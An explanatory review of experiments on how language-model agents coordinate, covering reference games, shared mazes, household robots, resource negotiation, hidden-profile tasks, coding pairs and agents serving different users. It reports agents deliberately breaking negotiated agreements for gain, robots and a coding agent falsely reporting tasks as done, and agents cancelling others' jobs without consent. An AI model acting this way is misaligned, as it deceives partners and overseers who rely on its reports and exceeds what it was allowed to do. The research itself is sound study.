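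The mixed pairs did worse, and the reason is also unclear. The two pairings with Claude Opus 4.5 placed only a quarter to a third of the baskets correctly in the first round, before they had any shared history. That suggests a more basic problem than missing pacts, perhaps in how one model reads the other's descriptions. The pairing with Claude as director used almost 2,700 words in that round, more than any other, but the extra detail didn't solve the problem. That pairing was also the only mixed one that ended clearly better than it began without a later collapse, but one or two runs are too few to tell whether the improvement came from learning or chance.

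### Repeated wording and shared history

Two agents may also repeat the same wording because they share a tendency to use it, rather than because they have agreed on it. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, devised a way to tell the difference. They compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with recordings of 42 human pairs in a game with coloured tangrams. One player describes a piece, the other picks it out from a board of 20, and they swap roles after each correct guess.

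The researchers also built artificial pairs by matching a round from one real pair with a round from another, where the players were discussing the same shape at about the same stage of the game. They then compared one speaker's words with those of the partner from the other pair. Both speakers had described the shape before, but never to each other. If shared wording comes from shared history, artificial pairs should have less wording in common than real ones.

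Human pairs fit this prediction. In real pairs, about one turn in five contained an expression that both partners used, while the 21 artificial pairs produced only 14 shared expressions in total. With GPT-5, about 98 percent of turns contained a shared expression in both real and artificial pairs. People invented labels like "the batman", while GPT-5 wrote descriptions such as "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch", which another copy would probably have written too.

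The 98 percent figure is less informative than it looks, because GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's. Almost any two descriptions of that length will share some wording, so shared history could hardly have raised the figure. When Wang and colleagues counted how much wording partners reused, real GPT-5 pairs reused slightly more than artificial ones in the middle rounds. The agents also had fewer chances to develop labels, because the researchers stopped a game as soon as an agent revealed the target's identifying tag. As a result, GPT-5 pairs mentioned each piece 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. But GPT-5 had barely shortened its descriptions by the second mention, when people had already shortened theirs.

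Other experiments disagree on whether models form conventions. According to *TRACE* (2026), Zhao and Conwell found in 2025 that human pairs improved from 78 to 96 percent over six rounds with tangrams, while pairs of agents built on five leading models formed no comparable conventions. But Jones and colleagues report in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) that pairs of language models became more accurate and more consistent in their wording over 50 rounds, while pairs of one person and one model did not.

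Jones and colleagues' players couldn't talk back and forth, but after every choice both saw which tangram the matcher had picked and whether it was right. The director therefore learned at once how the matcher had understood each description. Zeng and colleagues' pairs had to work this out in conversation and got their scores at the end of a round. Jones and colleagues' model pairs also began with low accuracy, which left them more room to improve. Either difference could explain their better result. The model pairs were part of the experiment's design, but Jones and colleagues didn't pre-register that part (record their plan for it beforehand), so the result needs repeating.

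### Whether shortening is a fair test

People shorten a description because words take effort and a label is enough once both partners know what it refers to. If a pair shortens its descriptions and stays accurate, that is good evidence of shared reference. A pair that keeps its descriptions long may also share reference but have no reason to save words. Hua and colleagues point out in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) that people form conventions to save effort, and that models have no awareness of this effort. They were able to train models to shorten their messages, but a model trained this way is imitating examples of efficient speech.

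Wang and colleagues didn't penalize long descriptions, just as the human players weren't told to be brief. They accept that this probably explains GPT-5's long descriptions, but argue that it can't explain why real pairs shared no more wording than artificial ones. Their argument is weakened by the fact that the measure of shared wording was already close to its maximum. Zeng and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to be concise and to prefer short turns, but it still wrote three times as much as people, so its length in that experiment wasn't just due to missing instructions.

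Short messages don't guarantee that partners will mean the same thing. When Jones and colleagues prompted a model to write more concisely, like a person, human-model pairs still performed poorly.

Accuracy is a more direct test, but some researchers consider it insufficient. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (2025), Imai and colleagues had copies of a model play a photo-matching game. The copies were nearly as accurate as people but less efficient, and the researchers concluded that high accuracy doesn't imply successful grounding. By Clark and Brennan's definition, though, partners only have to understand each other well enough for their current purpose. If the purpose is to match photographs, an accurate pair has met the criterion, however many words it used. Accuracy is misleading when agents succeed for the wrong reason, as when GPT-5.2 placed the right basket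 after receiving a description of a different one.

A fairer test would replace one of the partners after several rounds. The newcomer should do worse than the partner it replaced if the original pair had formed a pact, and just as well if the descriptions worked because they were complete. Wang and colleagues' artificial pairs can't show which is true, because nobody played those rounds and there were no guesses to score.

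The better result depends on what the agents are for. Two people moving furniture together all day benefit from shorthand like "the ugly one". But a buyer's agent that deals with many suppliers needs wording that any of them can understand, including a supplier whose agent was replaced last week.

### A maze in two halves

Places raise a further difficulty because agents must agree on how to name them before they can name any. *The Collaboration Gap* tests 32 models on this with six-by-six mazes. Each agent in a pair receives a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents can describe squares however they like, but they must agree on every move and have at most 50 turns.

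The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the agents' distance from the goal when they stop. If the shortest route is 8 steps and they stop 2 steps away, they score 0.75. GPT-4.1 reads each transcript to work out the route. To be lenient, the scoring program then tries many ways of interpreting the agents' coordinates and accepts the one that fits the maze best.

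Each model also solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. About half the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with the half-maps. Almost all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both half-maps. The researchers call this drop the collaboration gap. The difficulty of combining two half-maps can't explain it, because a model working alone has to do that too.

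The gap varied widely between models. On a set of 100 mazes, pairs of GPT-5 agents solved 97 percent, Grok 4 pairs 84 percent and o3 pairs 66 percent. GPT-4.1 pairs solved 23 percent and GPT-4.1 mini pairs 1 percent, although both models could solve such mazes alone. GPT-5's few failures were errors by the scoring program, and even on ten-by-ten mazes it was nearly as accurate with its copy as alone. All these models have successors, so the gap may have closed for the best current ones, at least on mazes this small. Some low scores understate what the agents did. For example, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents sometimes split up to explore separately, which the scoring program couldn't handle.

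### When (1,2) is two places

One pair of Grok 3 agents failed because of a misunderstanding about coordinates. The first agent wrote the row first, without saying so, and the second put the column first. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are written the same in either order, but the two squares next to the start are not. The square in row 1, column 2 was (1,2) to the first agent and (2,1) to the second, and the square in row 2, column 1 was the reverse.

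| Square | First agent's map | First agent's name | Second agent's map | Second agent's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the start | open | (1,2) | hidden | (2,1) |
| Below the start | hidden | (2,1) | wall | (1,2) |

The first agent suggested moving right to (1,2). The second agent replied that (1,2) was a wall, meaning the square below the start. The first agent took this to mean the square on the right, so it apologised and gave up the correct move, even though its own map showed that square was open. The agents then agreed to move down to (2,1), into the wall.

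The agents didn't notice the misunderstanding because swapping rows and columns, a permutation like Putnam's, leaves the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5). Each map hid most of what the other showed, so these were almost the only squares the agents could have used to check their coordinates. If the goal had been in row 5 and column 6, the first agent would have put it at (5,6) and the second at (6,5), and they could have seen the problem at once.

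Other mistakes made matters worse. The first agent had listed (2,1) as open, although its map didn't show that square. The second agent described (2,1) as "down", but its own system put that square to the right. The first message described the move both as "right" and as going to (1,2), which were different squares on the second agent's reading. The second agent could have noticed the misunderstanding by comparing the two descriptions.

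### Letting the stronger model begin

The more capable o3 avoided this problem in its opening message. It said that row 0 and column 0 were at the top left and that it would write the row first. It described what it could see in every square, then asked its partner about the two squares it needed for a safe first move. GPT-4.1 mini began by saying that it could move right and asking what its partner could see nearby.

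The researchers scored a large sample of conversations on whether each agent agreed on the start and goal, shared its map, and tried to combine the two maps. The score also reflected how early they combined them. Across 53 pairings, the average score correlated with success at 0.69. Planning more than three moves ahead was also associated with success, but only for agents that had first established these basics. Stronger models do all of this more often. The analysis adjusts for model strength, but it can't prove that the opening exchange caused the success.

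Experiments with mixed pairs give better evidence because the researchers could choose which model spoke first. The table shows average scores for some of these pairs.

| Pair | First-named begins | Second-named begins | First with its copy | Second with its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
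| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

When two different models were paired, their score usually fell between the scores each model got with a copy of itself, and it was higher if the stronger model went first. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash went first with Claude Sonnet 4, the pair scored higher than either model did with its own copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini did no better with each other than with their own copies.

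Models tend to copy the style of the model that goes first. When GPT-4.1 mini opened with a vague suggestion to move right, o3 named a square by row and column but no longer laid out its whole map, and planned only a step or two ahead. When o3 went first, GPT-4.1 mini adopted the system o3 had set up.

The researchers used a method they call relay inference. In one version, o3 wrote only the opening message and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini did the rest, which raised their score substantially. o3 had seen only half the maze, so the improvement didn't come from it giving them the route. When two weak models began the conversation, o3 helped less the later it took over from one of them.

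A firm could do the same by having a strong model write the first message of an order, with units and dates spelled out, and a cheaper model write the rest. The supplier's agent would still have to adopt those terms. Agents in the maze benefit from doing so, but in a negotiation between different models, one side might gain from leaving a term vague.

Mixed pairs were more likely to disagree than copies of one model, but disagreement could be useful. In one maze, Gemini 2.5 Flash objected that a square was a wall. Grok 3 mini answered that Gemini's earlier message had listed it as open, and Gemini checked its map and admitted the mistake. In the coordinate example, by contrast, the first Grok 3 agent relied on its partner's report over its own map.

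### Maps that differ

Agents in the maze know that "?" marks a square they can't see, but in the MapTask dialogues each person's map looks complete. Li and colleagues tested whether models can tell when two speakers mean different landmarks. In some cases the model saw only one speaker's map, which is closer to the position of a working agent, since it normally has its own records but not its partner's. The table gives the share of cases that Qwen3-VL-8B judged correctly. A reference is unsettled if the listener hasn't yet connected it to a landmark.

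| Seen besides the dialogue | Same landmark (9,435 cases) | Unsettled (3,403) | Different landmarks (239) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 69% | 47% |
| Both maps | 82% | 52% | 46% |
| Guide's map | 88% | 44% | 37% |
| Follower's map | 87% | 42% | 26% |

Giving the model both maps made little difference to how well it recognised real misunderstandings. Having both did harm mainly in unsettled cases, where the model classified the speakers as having understood each other too early. With only the follower's map, it missed about three misunderstandings in four. The example of the parked van suggests why, since the follower's map shows only one van and gives no sign that the guide means another.

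The model was also more confident when it had a map, including when it was wrong. With both maps, it was right 74 percent of the time overall, hardly better than the 72 percent it would have got by always answering that the speakers agreed.

Not every model shows this tendency. Maps made the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B less likely to report a match, and Gemma 3 12B rarely reported one. According to *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (2026), Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's labels may understate how much the speakers' knowledge differed.

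### Objects that neither agent has seen

Agents can also refer to an object that none of them has found. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) gave two simulated household robots tasks such as moving a kettle from one room to another. The robots started in different rooms, and each kept a private record of what it had seen. In one condition they couldn't talk. In another, sending a message used up a turn, and in a third, it didn't.

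When the robots could talk, they rarely got in each other's way, but they completed fewer tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in control, silent robots chose the same action on the same object in 94 percent of joint decisions. This fell to under 2 percent when they could use a turn to send a message, but task completion also fell, from 71 to 53 percent. It fell to 41 percent when messages didn't use a turn. Success also fell by 37 points with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 points with Mistral Large. All three models were old by 2026. The exact rates also need some caution, because the reported success rate of 0.706 for silent robots can't come from 80 tasks that each either succeeded or failed.

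Dongre and Hakkani-Tür checked every object, piece of furniture or room mentioned in a message against what the robots had seen. When sending a message used up a turn, 66 percent of these mentions were of things neither robot had seen. Only 12 percent passed on a new observation by mentioning something the sender had seen and the receiver hadn't.

In one conversation, two robots agreed that one of them had moved a kettle, although the simulated house contained no kettle. Their task was to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, and then put all three on a chair in the dining room. The first robot announced straight away that it had moved the kettle. The second had looked for the kettle without finding it, but confirmed that this step was complete. When the first robot admitted that it didn't know where the kettle was, the second insisted that it had already been moved. They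 gave up on the lamp and the backpack, and the second robot finally reported that it was placing the kettle on the chair. The talking robots completed none of the task's conditions, while the silent robots completed 83 percent.

Both robots had accepted that the kettle was in the entryway, so this may well have become common ground in Stalnaker's sense, though it was false. They also meant the same thing by "kettle". Their mistake was to treat a report that the kettle was there as if one of them had seen it.

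A robot can have good reason to mention an object that neither robot has seen. If it has to find a kettle, it needs to talk about the kettle before anyone has seen it, and Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's category includes such plans. In another task, one robot told the other where it had put a toy pineapple and how to place toy food next to it. Half of the things it named counted as unseen by both robots, but the pair completed the whole task, while the silent pair completed a third of it.

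Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also measured how much the robots' beliefs overlapped, and found that mentions of objects the sender hadn't seen cancelled the benefit of accurate messages. Part of this result follows from how they defined belief. When a robot mentions an object it hasn't seen, the measure adds the object to the receiver's beliefs but not to the sender's. Unless the receiver mentions the object in reply, it counts as a difference between their beliefs, even if both robots take it to exist.

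Software could catch some false reports by comparing each object mentioned in a message with the sender's record of what it has seen. This is easiest when messages use the simulator's exact names, such as "toy_pineapple_0". But robots that could word their messages freely mostly wrote phrases like "the lamp". In a sample of their messages, a search for exact names found only 15 percent of the object references that a language model identified.

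## Experiments on negotiation and pooling facts

In the household robot, basket and maze tasks, the agents shared a goal. Negotiating agents have partly conflicting goals, so they must also agree on who gets what and then keep to the agreement. Yao and colleagues studied this with a game in which two agents buy materials from a common stock for their private projects.

In each round the stock holds 10 units each of two materials and 6 of a third, for example wood, stone and gold at $1, $1.50 and $3 a unit. Each agent has $18 to spend on at most two of the materials. It also has three projects, which need particular materials and earn points each time the agent completes one. The agents can't see each other's projects. They send up to five messages each and then submit their orders separately. If the two orders together exceed the stock of any material (an overdraw), both agents score nothing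 for that round. Otherwise each sees what the other bought, but not how many points it earned.

Each game lasted four rounds. The researchers ran 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, pairing each model with a copy of itself and with each of the others. In half the games, one agent lost its memory of earlier rounds.

### How far the goals conflict

Yao and colleagues measure conflict with a compatibility ratio, M/C. M is the most the two agents can earn together in a round. C is the sum of what each could earn if it had the whole stock to itself.

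In one scenario, the first agent earns 9 points from every 3 stone, and the second earns 9 points from every 3 stone and 1 wood. Each could earn 27 points alone, so C is 54. But the 10 stone available are enough for only three of these projects in total. The best joint plan gives one agent 9 stone, for 27 points, while the other earns 2 points from a minor project that uses gold. M is therefore 29, and the ratio is 29/54, or about 0.54.

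The games used ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. At 1.0, both agents can earn their individual maximum in the same round if they choose plans that fit together.

Efficiency is the pair's total points divided by M. If the agents in this scenario divided the stone so that one earned 18 points and the other 9, their efficiency would be 27/29, or 93 percent, but the round wouldn't count as a best outcome. If they took 5 stone each, they would earn 22 points in total, and their efficiency would be 76 percent.

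Each agent had instructions to maximise its own reward, so it had little reason to accept 2 points while its partner took 27, unless they swapped places in the next round. Taking turns would earn each of them 58 points over four rounds. But in games where the projects stayed the same throughout, the higher score alternated over all four rounds only 2.2 percent of the time. Missing the best outcome is therefore weaker evidence of a misunderstanding than an overdraw, which helps neither agent.

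### What talk and disclosure changed

Yao and colleagues compared pairs of models that could talk with pairs that couldn't, using scenarios that every model had already solved alone with full information. Their averages cover only pairs of copies of the same model.

| Compatibility ratio | Efficiency without talk | Efficiency with talk | Rounds without an overdraw, no talk | Rounds without an overdraw, with talk |
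|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Talking helped a great deal, but pairs still fell well short when their goals conflicted, possibly because they hadn't told each other enough. To test this, the researchers ran another 120 games with GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, listing both agents' projects in each agent's instructions. Overdraws fell from 12.3 to 8.1 percent of rounds, and efficiency rose from 79.6 to 85.3 percent. The rate of best outcomes didn't reliably change (52.9 percent before and 50.0 percent after).

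Under strong conflict, an agent that can see both sets of projects can also see how much it would have to give up under the best joint plan. That can't fully explain why disclosure lowered the rate of best outcomes, because the rate also fell slightly at a ratio of 1.0, where neither agent has to give anything up. With disclosure, agents that had room to improve also repeated their previous orders more often, 46.7 percent of the time compared with 23.1 percent without it.

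Yao and colleagues chose this pair as the weakest mixed pair under strong conflict, but by their own figures Qwen with Sonnet 4.5 was weaker. The result may not hold for other pairs.

### One name for two projects

Disclosure did nearly eliminate failures in which the agents reasoned from incompatible ideas of the task. A language model that labelled the transcripts found such failures in 37.5 percent of this pair's rounds without disclosure and 1.0 percent with it.

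Some of these were failures of reference. The game uses the names "project_a", "project_b" and "project_c" for both agents' projects, although the two sets are different. In one conversation, an agent wrote that project_c needed two stone. Its partner replied that project_c needed five gold and one wood. Both insisted that their own instructions were correct, and both were right, because each was describing its own project.

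Another pair recovered from the same confusion. One agent said "there might be some confusion" and explained what "my project_b" needed. Its partner accepted the correction, and they reached the best outcome. Reusing names in the game makes this mistake easy, but businesses reuse names too, and both water firms might have an order number 1.

### Agreements lost between talk and action

Disclosure barely affected another failure, broken commitments, in which an agent announced one order and then submitted a different one. The labelling model flagged these in 14.8 percent of the pair's rounds without disclosure and 13.8 percent with it. Across the 720 games, it flagged them in 17.1 percent of all rounds and 41.7 percent of overdrawn ones. Its labels agreed moderately well with human labels on a sample of 40 rounds.

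In one game, an agent proposed taking 2 stone and 8 wood and leaving its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner, GPT-5 mini, accepted and ordered its share. The first agent then ordered 2 stone and 10 wood. Their orders added up to 12 wood when only 10 were available, so both scored nothing.

Yao and colleagues call this a failure of referential binding. To keep the agreement, the agent had to connect "8" with wood, with itself, and with the order it was about to submit. They think it didn't retrieve those connections when deciding its order. Its private reasoning supports this explanation, because it worked out the order from scratch based on its projects and never mentioned its own proposal. It did remember roughly how much stone its partner would take, so it hadn't forgotten the whole conversation.

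The agent may instead have broken the agreement on purpose. Ten wood would have let it complete its best project twice, for 18 points instead of 9. The instructions included a sample reply with the private thought "I should bluff". One of the researchers' examples of a broken commitment also looks deliberate. In it, an agent complained privately that its partner had lied in an earlier round, told the partner it was leaning towards fibre, and then ordered none.

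Deliberate defection is a poor explanation of the wood order, though. The partner had agreed to take 2 wood and had already submitted its order, so an agent that remembered this would have known that asking for 10 would leave it with nothing.

A third case has elements of both. Qwen 3.5 Flash proposed taking 6 stone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to take the other 4 and submitted its order. Qwen then calculated that it could earn 27 points with more stone, announced that it would take all 10, and told its partner to use "the remaining stone". It openly abandoned the deal for a bigger reward, but it also failed to notice that no stone would be left.

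The binding explanation fits the self-defeating orders best, but nobody knows what share of the broken commitments it explains, because the labelling model counted forgotten commitments together with deliberately broken ones. Yao and colleagues leave that question to later work. Repeating the agreed quantities to each agent just before it orders could test this, since the reminder should help an agent that loses track of its commitments but not one that intends to break them.

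More capable models might remember agreements better and still have an incentive to break them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 negotiation games and over 30 models. In those games, more capable agents raised the joint total but also took more from weaker partners.

*When Plans Collide*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, also reports that pairs of agents abandon agreed plans when they act. Its game seems to be the same as Yao and colleagues', so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation unless its data turn out to be separate.

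### When different models do better together

Pairs of different models did worse than pairs of GPT-5.2 in the basket task, but in the negotiation game they often did better than two copies of the same model. The table shows the results under the strongest conflict. An overdrawn round scores nothing, so dividing efficiency by the share of rounds without an overdraw gives the efficiency of those rounds.

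| Pair | Overdraws | Efficiency | Efficiency without overdrawn rounds | Best outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with its copy | 22.7% | 68.2% | 88% | 38.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with its copy | 30.0% | 63.7% | 91% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with its copy | 38.8% | 56.8% | 93% | 32.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 10.6% | 79.8% | 89% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 16.9% | 74.0% | 89% | 31.9% |
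| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 63.8% | 90% | 21.9% |

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini were more efficient together than either was with a copy of itself, although they reached fewer best outcomes than two copies of GPT-5 mini. Their advantage came from avoiding overdraws. In rounds without overdraws, all six pairs earned about nine-tenths of the possible total.

Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour helped the mixed pairs. Copies of a model may tend to claim the same material, much as the agents in Anthropic's experiment chose the same branch name. Yao's experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. A cautious partner could also help, but GPT-5 mini overdrew more often with a copy of itself than with either of the other models, so its caution can't be the whole reason.

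The advantage was smaller when goals were compatible. At a ratio of 1.0, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini were still the most efficient pair, at 97.9 percent, but each of the other two mixed pairs scored between the results its two models got when paired with copies of themselves.

Training agents differently can therefore help when they need to have different preferences, even if it hurts when they need to interpret something the same way. The game provides little evidence about different vocabularies, because all three models received the same rules and the same names for the materials.

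### Facts that nobody thinks to mention

Agents can also fail because they don't tell each other what they know. In a hidden profile task, the facts needed to find the right answer are split among the members of a group, while the facts they all have point to a wrong one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models.

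In one task, four agents choose a place of refuge. They can reach West City by a bridge, East Town by a tunnel, and North Hill by a driveway or on foot. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and that East Town has shelter and volunteers. They also know that the school on North Hill lacks privacy and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. Each agent has one further fact.

| Agent | Private fact |
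|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge. |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute. |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel. |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck. |

The first two facts together imply that the bridge will flood, and the last two imply that the tunnel is probably impassable. That leaves the driveway to North Hill. But the height of the river doesn't seem urgent to an agent that hasn't heard about the dam, so each agent has to mention its fact before it can know why the fact matters. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs, so an agent may not mention its fact, assuming everyone already knows it.

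People find these tasks hard too. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups talked much more about shared facts than about private ones. Li and colleagues compared people with GPT-4.1 on three tasks, including the one above.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
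| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when given all the facts but worse when a group had to pool them. Across all 65 tasks, groups of agents built on 15 models scored an average of 30.1 percent after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's groups did best, at 67.1 percent. How well a model did alone didn't reliably predict how well its groups did. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those it could solve with all the facts and usually failed without them, so its scores partly reflect this selection.

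More discussion didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1 groups did best with 15 rounds of messages and did worse with 20. Telling the agents that their information differed raised accuracy on the three tasks from about 23 to 37 percent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47 percent.

### Making agents put facts on the table

The agents did much better when they no longer chose what to share. On 18 tasks, the researchers automatically added everything each agent knew to its first message, and accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Once the facts were in the conversation, both models nearly always used them correctly.

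A less drastic method also raised scores, to 80.0 percent for GPT-4.1 and 72.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each of two rounds, every agent had to give one or two relevant facts and one reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and any remaining doubts before voting.

The size of these improvements is uncertain because the starting scores are oddly low. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0 percent on the full set of 65 tasks but 17.3 percent on these 18, even though the researchers picked 15 of them at random. Some other difference in the set-up may have lowered the baseline, but the high scores after disclosure don't depend on the baseline.

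An agent with a short list of facts can easily share them all, but a supplier's agent may have thousands of records, many of them confidential, and would have to guess which ones the buyer lacks. Asking for a reason against the option the agents currently favour is more practical because it gives the supplier's agent something to search for. If both agents expected an order at 10 percent below list price, the question "What could make this budget wrong?" might lead the supplier's agent to mention the recent price increase.

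In August 2026, Anthropic reported a similar test on newer models. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each model and counted how often a majority chose the right option. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents did so about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups using the other Anthropic models tested. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

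Random guessing would have been right half the time, so for most of the models the discussion left the group misled by the facts its members had in common. Anthropic concludes that performance rises with intelligence, contrary to what Li and colleagues found. The two tests differ in their models, tasks and scoring, so they don't settle whether the next model will do better. But the result for Mythos 5 shows that the failures on HiddenBench aren't a fixed limit of language models.

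An agent that readily accepts what only one partner reports would be easy to deceive. Anthropic tested this separately by having an agent choose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85 percent accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. Mythos 5 therefore did well both at using facts that only one agent had and at handling an unreliable source.

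### Coding pairs that break promises

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on 652 shared programming tasks, where partners have no reason to hide facts or break agreements. Each agent receives a different feature to add to the same program and works on its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time but can't see each other's changes. Software then merges their work and runs the tests for both features.

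Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Both members of a pair used the same model, so different training can't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from the separate workspaces, since an agent working alone can see all the code.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicts in which both agents had edited the same lines, but did not significantly change the success rate. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, and the program failed even though their changes merged cleanly.

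Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand and sorted them by cause:

- In 42 percent, one agent had explained its plans clearly, but its partner worked as though it hadn't.
- In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- In 26 percent, the agents failed to exchange what they needed, for example because one ignored a direct question.

One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. The agent gained nothing by reporting the work as finished, but its partner had relied on the report and had no way to inspect the work.

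Agents in the coding tasks also break promises that would benefit them both, so deliberate defection is less needed to explain the broken agreements in the negotiation game. Defection is still possible there, because only the negotiating agents had something to gain by breaking their promises. The coding failures also have other possible causes, such as an edit that went wrong without the agent noticing.

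In successful runs, agents tended to make promises specific enough to check. For example, Khatua and colleagues recommend pasting a function's exact form into a message instead of just saying that the function is ready. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicting edits in 29.4 percent of runs, compared with 51.5 percent for the rest. This doesn't prove that the early plan prevented the conflicts, because agents that plan early may also be better at the task in other ways.

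### Agents that serve different people

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested newer models in cases where each agent works for a different person. They compared a team of such agents with a coordinator, a single agent that received everyone's requests. Their 77 scenarios cover four settings, and 74 of them make up a benchmark called MAMUBench.

In one setting, agents working for different researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all the researchers' jobs. Teams that could exchange messages achieved 30 percent of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 12 percent with Claude Sonnet 5, while coordinators achieved 64 and 32 percent. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other researchers' jobs without the consent of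 those researchers' agents, at least 3.9 times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did.

A second setting tests whether agents can pool facts. Urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic, and an agent has to fit each of them in and rebook any patient who is displaced. An urgent patient's information arrives in one call in some scenarios and over two to five calls in others. When there are several calls, each caller has their own agent, and the callers may include relatives. The table gives the percentage of cases in which both the urgent patient and the displaced one got an appointment in time.

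| Model | Team, one call | Coordinator, one call | Team, several calls | Coordinator, several calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 70.2 | 84.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 44.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8 | 96.8 | 56.9 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6 | 89.9 | 44.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 76.3 |

Scattering the facts hurt teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents badly but hardly affected a GPT-5.6-sol coordinator that saw every call. Opus 5 teams did about equally well either way, so scattering the facts was not their main problem. In 80 percent of the cases they missed when the facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. These agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

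Opus 5 teams improved from 70.5 to 95.3 percent across all the scenarios when instructed to book the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The coordinator, which didn't get the same instructions, reached 84.3 percent.

### Reading messages before placing an order

In the setting closest to the bottle order, assistants for 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order or a booking. One person makes a special request, such as having only a side dish, and the agents succeed if the final order matches that request. Coordinators succeeded about twice as often as teams.

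In 94 to 99 percent of the team runs that ended in an order, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But in only 47 to 67 percent had it reached that agent's working context, the text the model reads before acting. The rest of the time, the agent placed the order while the message was still waiting. Agents respected the request in 56 to 68 percent of runs when it was in their context and in 19 to 36 percent when it wasn't.

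Paliskara and colleagues then made the ordering software reject orders from any agent with unread messages. They reran episodes in which the teams had failed, some with this rule and some unchanged.

| Change | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The agent must read its messages first | 73.1% | 62.3% |
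| The same rule, plus notes on each item and confirmation from its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Many failed runs succeeded when rerun unchanged, so the rule's benefit is the difference from the first row, about 28 points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Giving one agent sole control of the order made no real difference, presumably because that agent could also order too early. The extra notes and confirmations may have helped a little more, but the margins of error overlap.

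This rule adds little work and doesn't depend on how the agents were trained. If the supplier's notice of the new list price had been unread, the rule would have required the buyer's agent to read it before ordering. It wouldn't have prevented the confusion over "case", because both agents had already read every message about the order.

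## Experiments on teaching models to check and repair understanding

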